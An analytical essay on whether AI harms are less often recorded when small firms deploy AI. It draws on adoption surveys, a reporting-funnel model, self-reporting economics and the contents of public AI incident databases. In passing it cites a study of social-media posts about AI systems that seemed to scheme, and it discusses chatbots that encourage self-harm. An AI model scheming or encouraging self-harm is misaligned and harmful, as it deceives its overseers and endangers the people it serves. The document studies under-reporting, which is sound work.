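# Are harms from AI less often reported when many small firms use it?

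## The question, and how much AI small firms use

Firms of every size now use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers, draft documents, sort job applications and book appointments. Some of these uses cause harm, and some of that harm is recorded where outsiders can see it, such as in a public incident database, a court judgment or a regulator's file. Researchers and lawmakers rely on these records to judge how dangerous AI is. Under-reporting is the gap between the harm that happened and the harm on record. There is some reason to suspect that this gap is wider for small firms, such as clinics, law practices and shops, than for large ones, such as banks and hospital groups. There is little direct evidence, and much of the relevant research comes from related fields, such as medicines and workplace injuries, where under-reporting has been measured.

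Suppose a patient messages a national chain of 400 clinics about chest pain and a numb arm. The chain's booking assistant, a chatbot that answers patients' messages and finds them appointments, replies that this sounds like a strained muscle and offers a slot next week. Two days later the patient has a heart attack but survives. Now suppose the same assistant, from the same supplier, sends the same reply to a patient of a clinic with four staff, and that patient also has a heart attack two days later and survives.

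The harm at the chain may be more likely to become known than the harm at the clinic. The chain employs people to read complaints and lawyers to worry about the next case, and a newspaper would print its name. The clinic has a doctor, a nurse and two people at the front desk, and perhaps none of them reads the chat log. If the patient phones to complain, the doctor may apologise, switch the assistant off and tell nobody. But the clinic could also find out sooner, because a doctor who knows the patients by name may hear of the heart attack within a day, while a complaint to the chain sits in a queue.

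Both the chain and the clinic are deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their own work, whether or not they built it. The company that sold them the assistant is the provider, meaning the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The long tail is the many small deployers that each use AI a little but together use it a lot. Concentrated deployment is the same amount of use by one or a few large deployers.

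An AI incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that monitors such events, uses a similar definition. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue to which volunteers contribute, also includes alleged harms and near misses.

### What goes into an incident count

It is tempting to count the incidents at large firms, count those at small firms, and compare. The trouble, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, is that a raw count mixes at least three things. One is exposure: how much use an AI system gets, and so how many chances there are for it to do harm. Another is how often a single use ends in harm. The last is the reporting rate, the share of harms that occurred which reach a given record. ("Given" matters here, since a regulator's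 file and a database built from news stories may catch very different shares of the same harms.) Put as a formula:

incidents on record = exposure × harm per use × reporting rate

Readers can learn little from an incident count alone, as an invented example shows. Suppose a national chain's AI assistant handles a million bookings a year and does harm in one of every 10,000, and a fifth of those harms reach a database, which makes 20 recorded incidents. Suppose the same database holds only 2 incidents from small clinics. At least three quite different situations would produce that count of 2.

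| | Uses a year | Harms per 10,000 uses | Harms that occur | Reporting rate | Incidents on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National chain | 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Small clinics, if they use AI little | 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Small clinics, if their use is safer | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Small clinics, if most harms stay silent | 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 | 2% | 2 |

In the silent case, the small clinics harm as many patients as the chain does, so leaving them alone would be a bad mistake. But a regulator who saw only the last column might reasonably do that.

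The same confusion appears in real data. Mengesha and colleagues looked at conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise, though some of the twelve were safety tests or general warnings. They then estimated the totals from OpenAI's published percentages and from figures on chatbot use. By these estimates, bad responses rose from about 2.4 million to about 4 million, while the conversations in which one could have occurred rose from about 4 million to about 12 million. The share that went wrong therefore fell from roughly 60% to 33%, and the database held only a tiny fraction of the bad responses in both years. The estimates are rough, since they apply one company's numbers to all chatbots,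 but even if they were off by a factor of two or three, the database count would still be a poor guide to how often chatbots respond badly.

The question is only whether equally severe harms are reported at a lower rate when the firm deploying the AI is small.

The comparison is between harms of "equal severity" because a death is more likely to make the news than a wasted afternoon, whoever caused it. If large firms used AI for graver tasks, their harms would be reported more often for that reason, not because of the firms' size. A reporting rate must also be calculated from the number of harms, not the number of database entries. Mengesha and colleagues found that some entries in the AI Incident Database stand for hundreds of harms and others for just one. One faulty assistant at the chain might hurt 300 patients and be recorded as a single incident, while the same fault spread over 300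 clinics could produce 300 entries, or none.

Small firms could cause more or less harm per use than large ones. A four-person clinic has nobody to test an AI assistant before switching it on, but it may also give the assistant less to do. That question is separate from how many of the resulting harms are recorded, which depends on a series of steps between the harm and the record.

If harms from AI are reported less often when small firms use it, a move of AI into small firms could look like progress on safety. Mengesha and colleagues recommend watching trends rather than totals, because a steady bias in reporting cancels out when one year is compared with another. That is sensible, but it works only if the bias holds steady. Suppose 20% of large deployers' harms are reported and 2% of small deployers' harms are, and small deployers' share of all use grows from 20% to 40%. The average reporting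 rate then drops from 16.4% to 12.8%, and the number of recorded incidents falls by more than a fifth, even though AI is exactly as harmful as before.

### How many small firms use AI

How much this matters depends on how much of the exposure is in small firms. Official figures for Europe use the EU's size classes, in which micro firms have fewer than 10 staff, small firms 10 to 49, medium-sized firms 50 to 249, and large firms 250 or more. Any firm with fewer than 250 staff is a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) if its turnover or assets are also below a set limit.

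One in five EU businesses used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), up from 7.7% in 2021, according to The Brussels Times's *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The EU-wide figures by firm size are from 2024, when 41% of large firms, 21% of medium-sized firms and 11% of small firms used AI, according to Eurostat data repeated in Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026). Newer national figures show higher use, which still rises with firm size. In Latvia this year, 62.9% of large firms, 28.8% of medium-sized firms and 15.3% of small firms used at least one AI technology, according to *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026), from the national statistics office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde. Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, found much the same pattern in 2025. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*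 (Colajanni, 2026), a working paper for the European chambers of commerce, found that SMEs were behind larger firms in every country it studied.

Germany has the most recent figures for a large economy. Destatis, the federal statistics office, reported in *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) that 37% of firms with at least ten staff use AI, up from 26% a year earlier. The share is 73% among large firms and 33% among small ones, according to Retail-News' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI* (2026). In 2025 the shares were about 57% and 23%, according to Eurostat data cited in *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026). AI use rose by more percentage points among large firms but grew faster proportionally among small firms, which are far more numerous.

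All of these European surveys exclude firms with fewer than ten staff, so they don't cover the four-person clinic.

Every two weeks the U.S. Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to a new batch of 200,000 firms, including those with a single employee but not self-employed people without staff. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six latest rounds up to early October 2026. Among firms with 250 or more staff, 40.7% had used AI in the previous two weeks. The rate falls as firms get smaller, to 21.1% among those with five to nine staff, then rises to 23.3% among those with one to four. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, describe AI use across the same survey in more detail and call the pattern by size J-shaped.

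*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, gives the shares of firms and jobs in each class, which help in interpreting those rates.

| Staff | Share of US firms | Share of US jobs | Share of firms using AI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 21–24% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

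Firms below the EU's 250-staff line thus account for about 99% of American firms and 44% of jobs. Multiplying across the rows suggests that, roughly, fewer than 2% of the firms that use AI have 250 or more staff, but these firms account for about two-thirds of the jobs in AI-using firms. If jobs are any guide to use, smaller firms account for about a third of the exposure, spread across nearly all the deployers.

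### What counts as "using AI"

Jobs are an imperfect guide to AI use because these surveys record only a yes or a no for a whole firm. A hospital group whose marketing team drafts posts with a chatbot counts the same as a clinic whose AI assistant handles every booking. Allen points out that a large firm is more likely to answer yes simply because it has more people and activities, even where AI matters less to its business. The rise in adoption with firm size therefore probably exaggerates how much more AI large firms use per employee.

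The wording of the question affects the answers a lot. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out tasks like drafting emails. It now asks about use in "any of its business functions". About 12% of the largest firms answered yes to the old question in September 2025, and around 30% answered yes to the new one by February 2026. On 19 October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison reasonably wonders whether that will affect the replies. Before that change, the Bureau's examples of AI were machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition, so a firm that answered yes may have been using a chatbot for patients or a phone menu with voice recognition.

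Estimates also depend on who answers the survey. The digital industry association Bitkom puts AI use among German firms in 2026 at 57% in *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), twenty percentage points above Destatis's figure. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI. A Eurobarometer poll this autumn found that 42% of SMEs and slightly larger "mid-caps" in the EU use AI or algorithmic management, but only in a limited and experimental way, according to Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI*. The official surveys are the better guide to differences by size, because their samples include many small firms and they use the same definitions for firms of every size. However, only about one firm in ten answered the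 American questions on AI last winter, according to Bonney and colleagues.

Some firms do not know that their workers use AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function, while workers used it for their own tasks in 23%, and they note that either can happen without the other. If a receptionist pastes a patient's message into a free chatbot and copies out the reply, the clinic is using AI, even if the owner would report no use to the Census Bureau. Adoption figures miss that exposure, and any harm it caused would be even harder to trace.

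Free tools are common among firms that know they use AI. *KI in Unternehmen* (Engels and Scheufen, 2026), from the German Economic Institute, reports that about 61% of firms in industry and related services use AI, and that half of those rely on free tools alone. Few companies supply such tools. Mengesha and colleagues put OpenAI's share of chatbot users at around 60% at the end of 2025, down from about 80% two years earlier. That figure includes private users, so it is only weak evidence of what small firms use. Still, many small firms probably depend on the same few companies' models, either directly or through another vendor's product, such as a booking system. A fault in one model could then affect thousands of small firms in the same week, with each firm seeing only a single odd reply.

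## How firm size can change whether a harm is recorded

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six stages that a harm must pass through to enter a public incident database. Someone must be in a position to notice the harm (detection) and then recognise that an AI system contributed to it (attribution). Someone must make a record that survives (recording), and the record must reach a person who reports it (disclosure). The database must then pick up the report (capture), and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

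Some kinds of harm drop out of the funnel more often than others. Mengesha and colleagues attribute this partly to how visible and newsworthy a harm is, which language people report it in, and whether victims can make themselves heard. They do not list firm size, but it plausibly matters at most stages of the funnel.

### From the heart attack to the database

In the earlier example, a booking assistant told a patient with chest pain to wait a week. Besides its complaints staff, the national chain can use software to search its chat logs for dangerous replies, which the four-person clinic probably can't. But for a harm as obvious as a heart attack, a doctor who knows the patients may detect as much as the chain does. Less obvious harms are harder to detect. If a recruiter's screening tool wrongly rejects an applicant because of her age, she gets the same email as everyone else it rejects,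 and the recruiter never hears from her again. The fault shows up only when someone compares a large number of decisions, and a recruiter that fills 20 jobs a year makes too few for that.

After hearing about the heart attack, the doctor still has to suspect the assistant, find the chat and read it. She might easily assume that the patient played down the symptoms. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of posts on the social network X about AI systems that seemed to scheme, warns that less technical users may not recognise such behaviour as worth mentioning. Few four-person clinics employ anyone technical. A large firm often does, but the person who handles complaints, the medical director and the engineers who can open the logs may hardly know each other. If the doctor in the small clinic thinks to investigate, she can do it all herself in ten minutes.

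The large firm has a clearer advantage in recording, because it has complaint forms, ticket numbers and rules on how long to keep files. The clinic may have only the supplier's chat log, which the supplier may delete after a few weeks. If the receptionist used a free chatbot, the only trace may be in a personal account. However, a large firm also has lawyers, who sometimes advise people not to write things down.

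Someone then has to pass the record on. Patients can do this themselves, but *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), which proposes systems for collecting such reports from the public, notes that people may stay silent if reporting is too burdensome or if they don't know they can do it. The same applies to the owner of a small firm. A chain probably has a compliance officer who knows which incidents to report to which regulator, whereas the clinic's doctor may never have heard of an AI incident database. But the chain also has a brand to protect. It can offer the patient a settlement on condition of silence, and its staff may have signed confidentiality agreements, which *Scheming in the wild* gives as a reason professional developers may not share what they see. A doctor who apologises in person seldom asks the patient to sign anything, so the patient is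 free to tell others.

In most cases, a journalist has to learn of a harm before it is recorded, because the public databases take most of their material from the news. Firm size probably matters most at this step. A harm that would put a large clinic chain in a national newspaper might, at a small-town clinic, make only the local paper, if the town still has one. Publicity about the chain also brings out more cases, because other patients recognise the name and come forward. When the story is about a small clinic, patients of unrelated clinics that use the same AI assistant have no reason to think it concerns them.

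Firm size hardly affects whether a harm falls within a database's scope. The AI Incident Database has no rule against small deployers. An editor needs to know that AI was involved, so a local report that mentions only "a booking error" would be excluded at this last stage, but the underlying cause would be the earlier failure to attribute the error to AI.

### How the stages multiply

The biases at the different stages compound, as Mengesha and colleagues note, and their combined effect is larger than it might seem. The figures below are invented, and each is the share of harms reaching a stage that get through it. The table leaves out scope because it is assumed to affect both firms equally.

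| Stage | Large firm | Small firm | Large firm's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 times |
| Attribution | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.75 times |
| Recording | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 times |
| Disclosure | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 times |
| Capture | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 times |
| All five multiplied | 5.7% | 0.16% | 35 times |

Out of 10,000 harms at large firms, 567 would reach the database, compared with 16 out of 10,000 equally severe harms at small firms. The gap is 35-fold because the differences at each stage multiply. A harm at a large firm is at most three times as likely as one at a small firm to pass any single stage, and only 1.5 times as likely to be detected.

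Because the shares are multiplied, a remedy that raises only one of them also has a limited effect. Suppose a law made every small firm keep perfect records, raising the record-keeping share from 0.5 to 1. The small firm's reporting rate would double to 0.32%, still about 18 times lower than the large firm's. Disclosure has more room to improve, since the small firm's share there starts at 0.1.

Estimating each share separately, over all harms, and then multiplying the shares gives too low a result. Dramatic harms are both easy to detect and attractive to newspapers, so harms that pass the early stages have a better than average chance of passing the later ones. A victim can also skip some of the stages inside the firm by going straight to a reporter or a court.

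### Why a small firm sees no pattern

Suppose an AI assistant causes harm in one of every 20,000 conversations. A large firm that uses it for 2 million conversations a month can expect 100 harms a month. Even if its staff miss most of them, they will soon have many similar complaints, and somebody will look for what the complaints have in common.

Now spread the same 2 million conversations over 4,000 small firms, so that each has 500 a month. The assistant still does 100 harms a month in total, but each firm can expect only 0.025, or one in 40 months. Over a year that is an average of 0.3 per firm. The Poisson formula, which applies to rare events that happen independently of each other, then gives the chance that a firm has exactly *k* harms in a year:

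P(*k*) = 0.3^*k* × e^(−0.3) / *k*!

| Harms in a year | Share of firms | Firms out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 2,963 |
| One | 22.2% | 889 |
| Two or more | 3.7% | 148 |

About 1,200 people a year are harmed, the same as at the single large deployer. But almost three-quarters of the small firms have no cases that year, and most of the others have just one, which could easily look like a fluke. Only 148 firms have two or more cases to compare.

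Staff recognise only some of these harms. With the invented shares from the table above, a small firm detects 40% of its harms and traces 40% of those to the AI, so it recognises about one in six. On that assumption, only four or five of the 4,000 firms would recognise two harms in the same year, while the large deployer would recognise 42 a month.

Small firms would find it just as hard to notice a change for the worse. If a faulty update doubled the rate of harm, the large deployer's monthly count would rise from about 100 to about 200. Chance alone normally moves that count by 10 or so, so anyone keeping a tally would notice within a month. At a small firm, the yearly average would rise from 0.3 to 0.6, and more than half of the small firms would still have no harm that year.

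Having few cases to compare seems to be the best reason to expect a lower reporting rate among small firms, because it applies even to firms that are careful and honest. An owner who carefully reads every chat log still has only 500 conversations a month to compare. The argument applies mainly to harms that can be recognized only by comparing cases, such as biased rejections or slightly wrong doses. Some other harms should be recognizable from a single chat, such as one in which a patient mentions a numb arm and the assistant suggests a strained muscle.

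Real harms are also unlikely to be independent, because many firms rely on the same few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, says that three companies' foundation models (general-purpose models on which other products run) account for over 80% of deployments. But even if a shared defect caused all 100 of a month's harms in a single day, few of the 4,000 firms would see more than one. The supplier might see the pattern if it pooled the complaints.

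### When it pays to report

So far the small firm has failed to notice or failed to pass on what it knew. It might also keep quiet on purpose. Economists have a simple model of that choice, set out by Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Somebody who has done harm can own up and pay a penalty *r*. If they stay silent, an authority examines them with probability *p*, and if it does, they pay a larger penalty *s*. They will report if

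*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

that is, if owning up costs no more than silence costs on average. The model is about breaches of law, but the reasoning carries over if *r* and *s* include compensation and lost customers as well as fines.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that reporting the heart attack would cost $20,000, and that concealing it would cost $500,000 if it came out. The chain thinks there is a 20% chance of that, so concealment would cost it $100,000 on average, and it reports the heart attack. The clinic thinks the chance is 2%, so concealment would cost it only $10,000 on average, and it doesn't report.

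The result depends on harm at a small firm being less likely to be discovered. That is plausible, because a regulator or reporter with limited time will find more harm by investigating a chain than a single clinic, and a chain has more employees who might talk. But it is not certain, because people in a small town may also talk about harm at a local clinic.

Kaplow and Shavell also argue that an authority should set the penalty for those who report at *p* × *s*. Everyone who did harm then reports it, and the authority saves the cost of examining them without weakening the deterrent. This means taking *s* × (1 − *p*) off the full penalty, which is a discount of 80% for the chain and 98% for the clinic. The reduced penalty of $20,000 in the example is a 96% discount, which is enough to get the chain to report but not the clinic. A single discount for all firms will therefore tend to bring in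 those that the authority was most likely to catch anyway.

People often don't report, and Kaplow and Shavell suggest three explanations. The discount for reporting may be too small. People may underestimate the risk or the penalty, or not know that they did anything reportable, like the paper's example of a firm that doesn't realise a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. And some people know from their circumstances that they are unlikely to be found out. Ignorance and a low risk of discovery both seem more likely in small firms. A letter can tell a firm what it should report, but a firm that correctly believes it is unlikely to be found out needs an inspector or a bigger discount.

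Some evidence from pollution enforcement suggests that larger companies are more likely to report their own violations. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or dropped part of the penalty for companies that disclose and correct their violations. *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws*, Stretesky's final report to the agency, compared 551 companies that had used this policy in fiscal years 1999 and 2000 with 551 that the EPA had caught. Each extra unit on an index combining sales and number of employees multiplied the odds that a company was a self-reporter by about 2.6, and the average self-reporter was roughly one unit larger than the average company in the other group. Stretesky suggests this is because large companies can afford compliance officers and other experts who keep up with the rules.

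After Stretesky allowed for size and other differences, companies that had faced more inspections or enforcement were no more likely to report themselves. This fits poorly with the theory, in which a higher chance of discovery should lead to more reports. Letters telling companies about the policy seemed to work better on small companies than on large ones. Both results suggest that small companies' silence was due more to not knowing about the policy than to weighing their chance of being caught.

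The study's main limit is that it includes only violations the EPA eventually learned of. Violations that nobody reported or caught, which matter most here, are missing from both groups. Large companies would also look more likely to self-report if inspectors simply caught small ones more often. And most of the self-reports were about paperwork, with 58% concerning a law that requires companies to report on the hazardous chemicals they handle, against 8% of the cases the EPA discovered itself. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big field, small potatoes*, likewise found that the typical violation companies disclosed under the policy was relatively minor. Large firms may be much less willing to report an injured patient than a missing form.

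### Firms that cannot pay

A small firm may also be "judgment proof", the legal term for a party that cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a party has too little reason to avoid causing harm. If it has $30,000, it treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because it would lose everything either way.

How far parties with few assets fall short on care depends on the law. Under strict liability, where a party pays for any harm it causes however careful it was, those with very few assets take no care, and care then rises with assets. Under a negligence rule, where only the careless pay, those with very few assets still take too little care. But once their assets pass a certain level, which is less than the whole loss, they take all the care the law requires, because that frees them from liability. A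 clinic under a negligence rule might therefore test its booking assistant properly even if its savings are modest.

Shavell's article covers care and insurance, not reporting, but it connects easily to the model of self-reporting, in which the largest possible penalty may be read as the wrongdoer's wealth. Suppose the clinic has $80,000. It can then pay at most $80,000 of the $500,000 penalty for concealment, so at a 2% chance of discovery, the average penalty for silence is only $1,600. Even at the chain's 20% chance, it would be $16,000, less than the $20,000 for reporting. Lack of money could therefore be enough to keep the clinic quiet, even if outsiders watched it as closely as they watch the chain.

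A victim's lawyer who works for a share of the winnings has little reason to sue a firm that can't pay, and without a lawsuit there is no court record for a journalist or a database editor to find. Insurance would help the firm pay, but Shavell explains why firms with few assets buy too little of it. If a firm with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for covering the $70,000 it would never have paid itself. Below a certain level of assets, it makes sense for a firm to buy no insurance, and then there is also no insurance claim that might record the harm.

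These predictions fit some small firms much better than others. A shop or a one-person recruiter may have few assets and little insurance. Doctors and lawyers often have to carry liability insurance, and they can also lose their licence to practise. Shavell notes that criminal penalties can deter people with too few assets to be deterred by damages, and the threat of losing a licence probably works similarly. It is less clear whether this threat makes a doctor more honest, since she might fear losing her licence whether she admits a harm or conceals it.

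Compulsory insurance for everyone is one obvious answer, but it has drawbacks. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that it tends to improve incentives to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken them when insurers can't. An insurer can check whether a clinic has a fire alarm more easily than whether anyone reads its chat logs. The insurance may also not cover AI. According to Trout and colleagues, most of the risk from AI agents now falls under ordinary policies that don't mention it, and insurers have begun to write exclusions. A clinic with a good policy could therefore be uninsured for harm done by its booking assistant.

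### Why large firms might hide more

There is a good case that harms are instead reported more often when many small firms use AI. A large firm has more people who could report a harm, but it also has people whose job is to limit the damage to the firm, and they are better at this than a doctor in a small practice who feels guilty about the harm.

The best evidence comes from cyberattacks, where firms face a similar choice about how much to write down. *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022) reported that companies that suspect a breach increasingly call a lawyer first, and the lawyer then coordinates everyone else. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) traced the lawyers' dominant role partly to their supposed ability to keep the findings confidential. After a federal judge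 ordered a company to give its forensic report to the people suing it, lawyers responded by cutting down on written reports from outside investigators, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). When investigators do write reports, lawyers often tell them to leave out "gratuitous language" about best practices, according to the technology news site The Stack.

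*Big field, small potatoes* observes that firms hesitate to audit themselves for environmental violations because they fear others will use the findings against them. If large firms treat AI harms the same way, they could lose their advantage over small firms in recording them, and might even prefer not to look. A four-person clinic is unlikely to have a lawyer on hand to advise it against looking.

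The model of self-reporting can also predict that the larger firm reports less. Suppose the chain's assistant hurt 300 patients, and admitting to one case would give the other 299 the evidence they need to claim. If each claim is worth $50,000, admitting it would cost the chain $15 million. If concealment has a 20% chance of being discovered and would then cost twice as much, its expected cost is only $6 million, so the chain stays silent. The clinic has only one patient to compensate and doesn't risk a class action.

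Large companies say very little about their AI incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) studied 1,901 incidents involving companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, such as Alphabet and Meta. These companies must tell investors about their material risks and can be held liable for misleading them. They reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. In half the cases, the company had not disclosed even the general type of risk, either before the incident or in its next regular filing. The law requires them to disclose only risks that a reasonable investor would think important. One patient's heart attack may be the worst thing that happens all year in a four-person clinic, but it will rarely be important to investors in a company worth billions.

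The study does not compare large firms with small private ones, so it cannot show that large firms are *more* silent. It also starts from incidents already in a public database, which were recorded despite the companies' silence because somebody else supplied the information. That fits the suspicion that much of large firms' visibility comes from the press and their many customers, and little from their own openness. Small firms would need to be much more open to make up for the lack of attention.

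With other figures, harms at small firms are more likely to be reported. Suppose a large firm detects 40% of harms, attributes 50% of those to the AI, records 60% of what is left and discloses 5% of that, and 50% of its disclosures reach the database. Its reporting rate is 0.3%. Suppose a small firm, where everybody knows the customers, detects 70% of harms, attributes 60% of those to the AI, records 50% of what is left and discloses 20% of that, and 10% of its disclosures reach the database. Its rate is higher, at 0.42%, even though the large firm still gets five times as much press attention. These figures seem as reasonable as the ones that produced a 35-fold gap in the other direction. Choosing between the two sets would require measurements by firm size, like those that exist for workplace injuries and data breaches.

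## Public databases of AI incidents

Public databases of AI incidents are the obvious place to look for such measurements, and researchers mostly use three. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues checked it this year. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (the OECD monitor) held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository held 905 in May 2024.

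### How an incident gets in

Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database by filling in a web form with a link to a published report, usually a news article. An editor checks that the report describes a specific harm or near miss, and files it with any other reports of the same event. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 4,932 came from 123 named people, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934. Most contributors send in articles they happen to come across, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to cover foreign news.

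Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named contributors had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database by May 2024. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, report that the top submitters are current or former editors of the database. One prolific submitter told them informally about stopping work on an incident when new articles added nothing interesting or time ran out.

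The database's coverage therefore depends heavily on what these few people read. According to Agarwal and Nene, the biggest sources were the Guardian (143 reports), The Verge (95) and the New York Times (94), followed by the Washington Post, Wired, Vice, Reuters and the BBC. None of these is a local paper, where a harm at a small clinic would most likely appear, if anywhere.

The AIAAIC repository also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication, but its scope is wider. It includes controversies, such as Adobe training its image generator on competitors' images. But it defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", so an AI assistant's error that only a doctor and patient know about doesn't count, however serious it is.

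The OECD monitor uses software instead of volunteers. A news-intelligence platform supplies clusters of articles about the same AI-related event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and everything else. The software handles four days of news at a time, so an article that appears a week after the first one can create a second entry for the same event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and got 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

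Duplicate entries probably inflate the count for large firms more than for small ones. A lawsuit against a famous company can stay in the news for months, with a new entry each time coverage resumes. A local paper is likely to write about an incident at a small clinic once, if at all.

All three databases thus depend mainly on journalists, although the AI Incident Database also accepts court filings, academic articles and social media posts. Daniel Atherton, an editor there, said in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) that journalists cover only some incidents and contributors submit only some of the incidents covered. Atherton still considers news one of the best public sources.

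Companies could submit their own incidents, and the database's founder, Sean McGregor, hoped they would. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) reports that after eight years this sharing has not developed as hoped, and blames companies' fear that written records will help people sue them, as they fear with cyberattacks. Many companies instead keep user complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without the word "harm". McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This advice suits a bank, but a shop has no in-house lawyers or engineers to carry it out.

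Official responses are just as scarce. Since 2023 the editors have tried to tag public statements in which a developer or deployer acknowledges an incident. Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports with this tag and found that only five qualified. The others mostly quoted victims and lawmakers, or contained remarks a company made only because a journalist or regulator asked.

Editors also have to decide how to record repeated incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a category of "variants", which have the same causes, AI system and type of harm as an incident already in the database. Suppose one supplier's booking assistant gives the same bad advice at 300 small clinics. The first case might become an incident and the next few might become variants, but journalists would have little reason to write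 about the fortieth clinic, because the fault would no longer be news. A fault that affects many small firms could therefore leave a single entry, probably with the supplier's name in the title.

### Whose names are in the databases

Richards and colleagues analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025. Their list of "Big Tech" had 16 names from 12 companies, with names such as Google, YouTube and Alphabet listed separately. It also included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tesla and the Chinese companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. At least one of the 16 names appeared as developer or deployer in 35% of incidents.

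Large technology companies' share is higher among incidents in which one organisation both built and used the system, which make up almost 45% of the total. Richards and colleagues put the share at 68%, but their other figures imply about 53%. They write that users were harmed in 174 of the incidents in which a large technology company had both roles, or 76% of them. That implies about 229 such incidents, out of roughly 430 in which one organisation had both roles.

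A small clinic or recruiter usually buys its AI from another organisation, so it belongs in a different group. Among incidents where Richards and colleagues could identify both the developer and the deployer, and the two were different organisations, 37% involved a government body that had harmed members of the public. A third of those concerned the police. Seven involved ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects the interests of the small team that submitted many of the reports.

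Agarwal and Nene listed the deployers that appeared most often among the 657 incidents in May 2024. Tesla came first with 39 incidents, ahead of Facebook with 36 and Google with 28. Amazon had 21, OpenAI 20 and the driverless-taxi company Cruise 12. The database listed the deployer as "unknown" in another 23 incidents.

These six companies account for at most 24% of the incidents. The other deployers are police forces, hospitals, universities, individuals and firms of every size, and nobody has sorted them.

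Richards and colleagues found that both developer and deployer were unknown in 9.4% of incidents, and that 80% of these involved deepfakes, which are fake images, videos or voices made with AI. Most of the unknown deployers are probably scammers and pranksters rather than small firms that journalists didn't name. In one case, an anonymous caller imitated the voice of a Canadian couple's son and asked them for money for legal fees.

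Unknown developers are much more common than unknown deployers. According to Booth, the developer is unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which adds classifications to the same database, puts the share at almost half of all incidents. Atherton told Booth that when a scam spreads on Facebook or Instagram, reporters name Meta but seldom find out which tool the scammer used. The totals for large companies therefore include some incidents in which someone else misused their platforms.

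### Large companies' own filings

Allmendinger and colleagues, who found that large companies themselves reported only 1.7% of the incidents studied, also give the best overview of the three databases together. They merged the records from January 2016 to September 2026 and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents. They then used two language models to label each incident by the kind of harm, who suffered it, and who provided and deployed the system. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels closely matched a human's.

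Only 2,230 of the 9,001 incidents, about a quarter, involved a company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 1,901 of these, the company had made filings both before and after the incident, so Allmendinger and colleagues could compare the incident with what the company had told investors.

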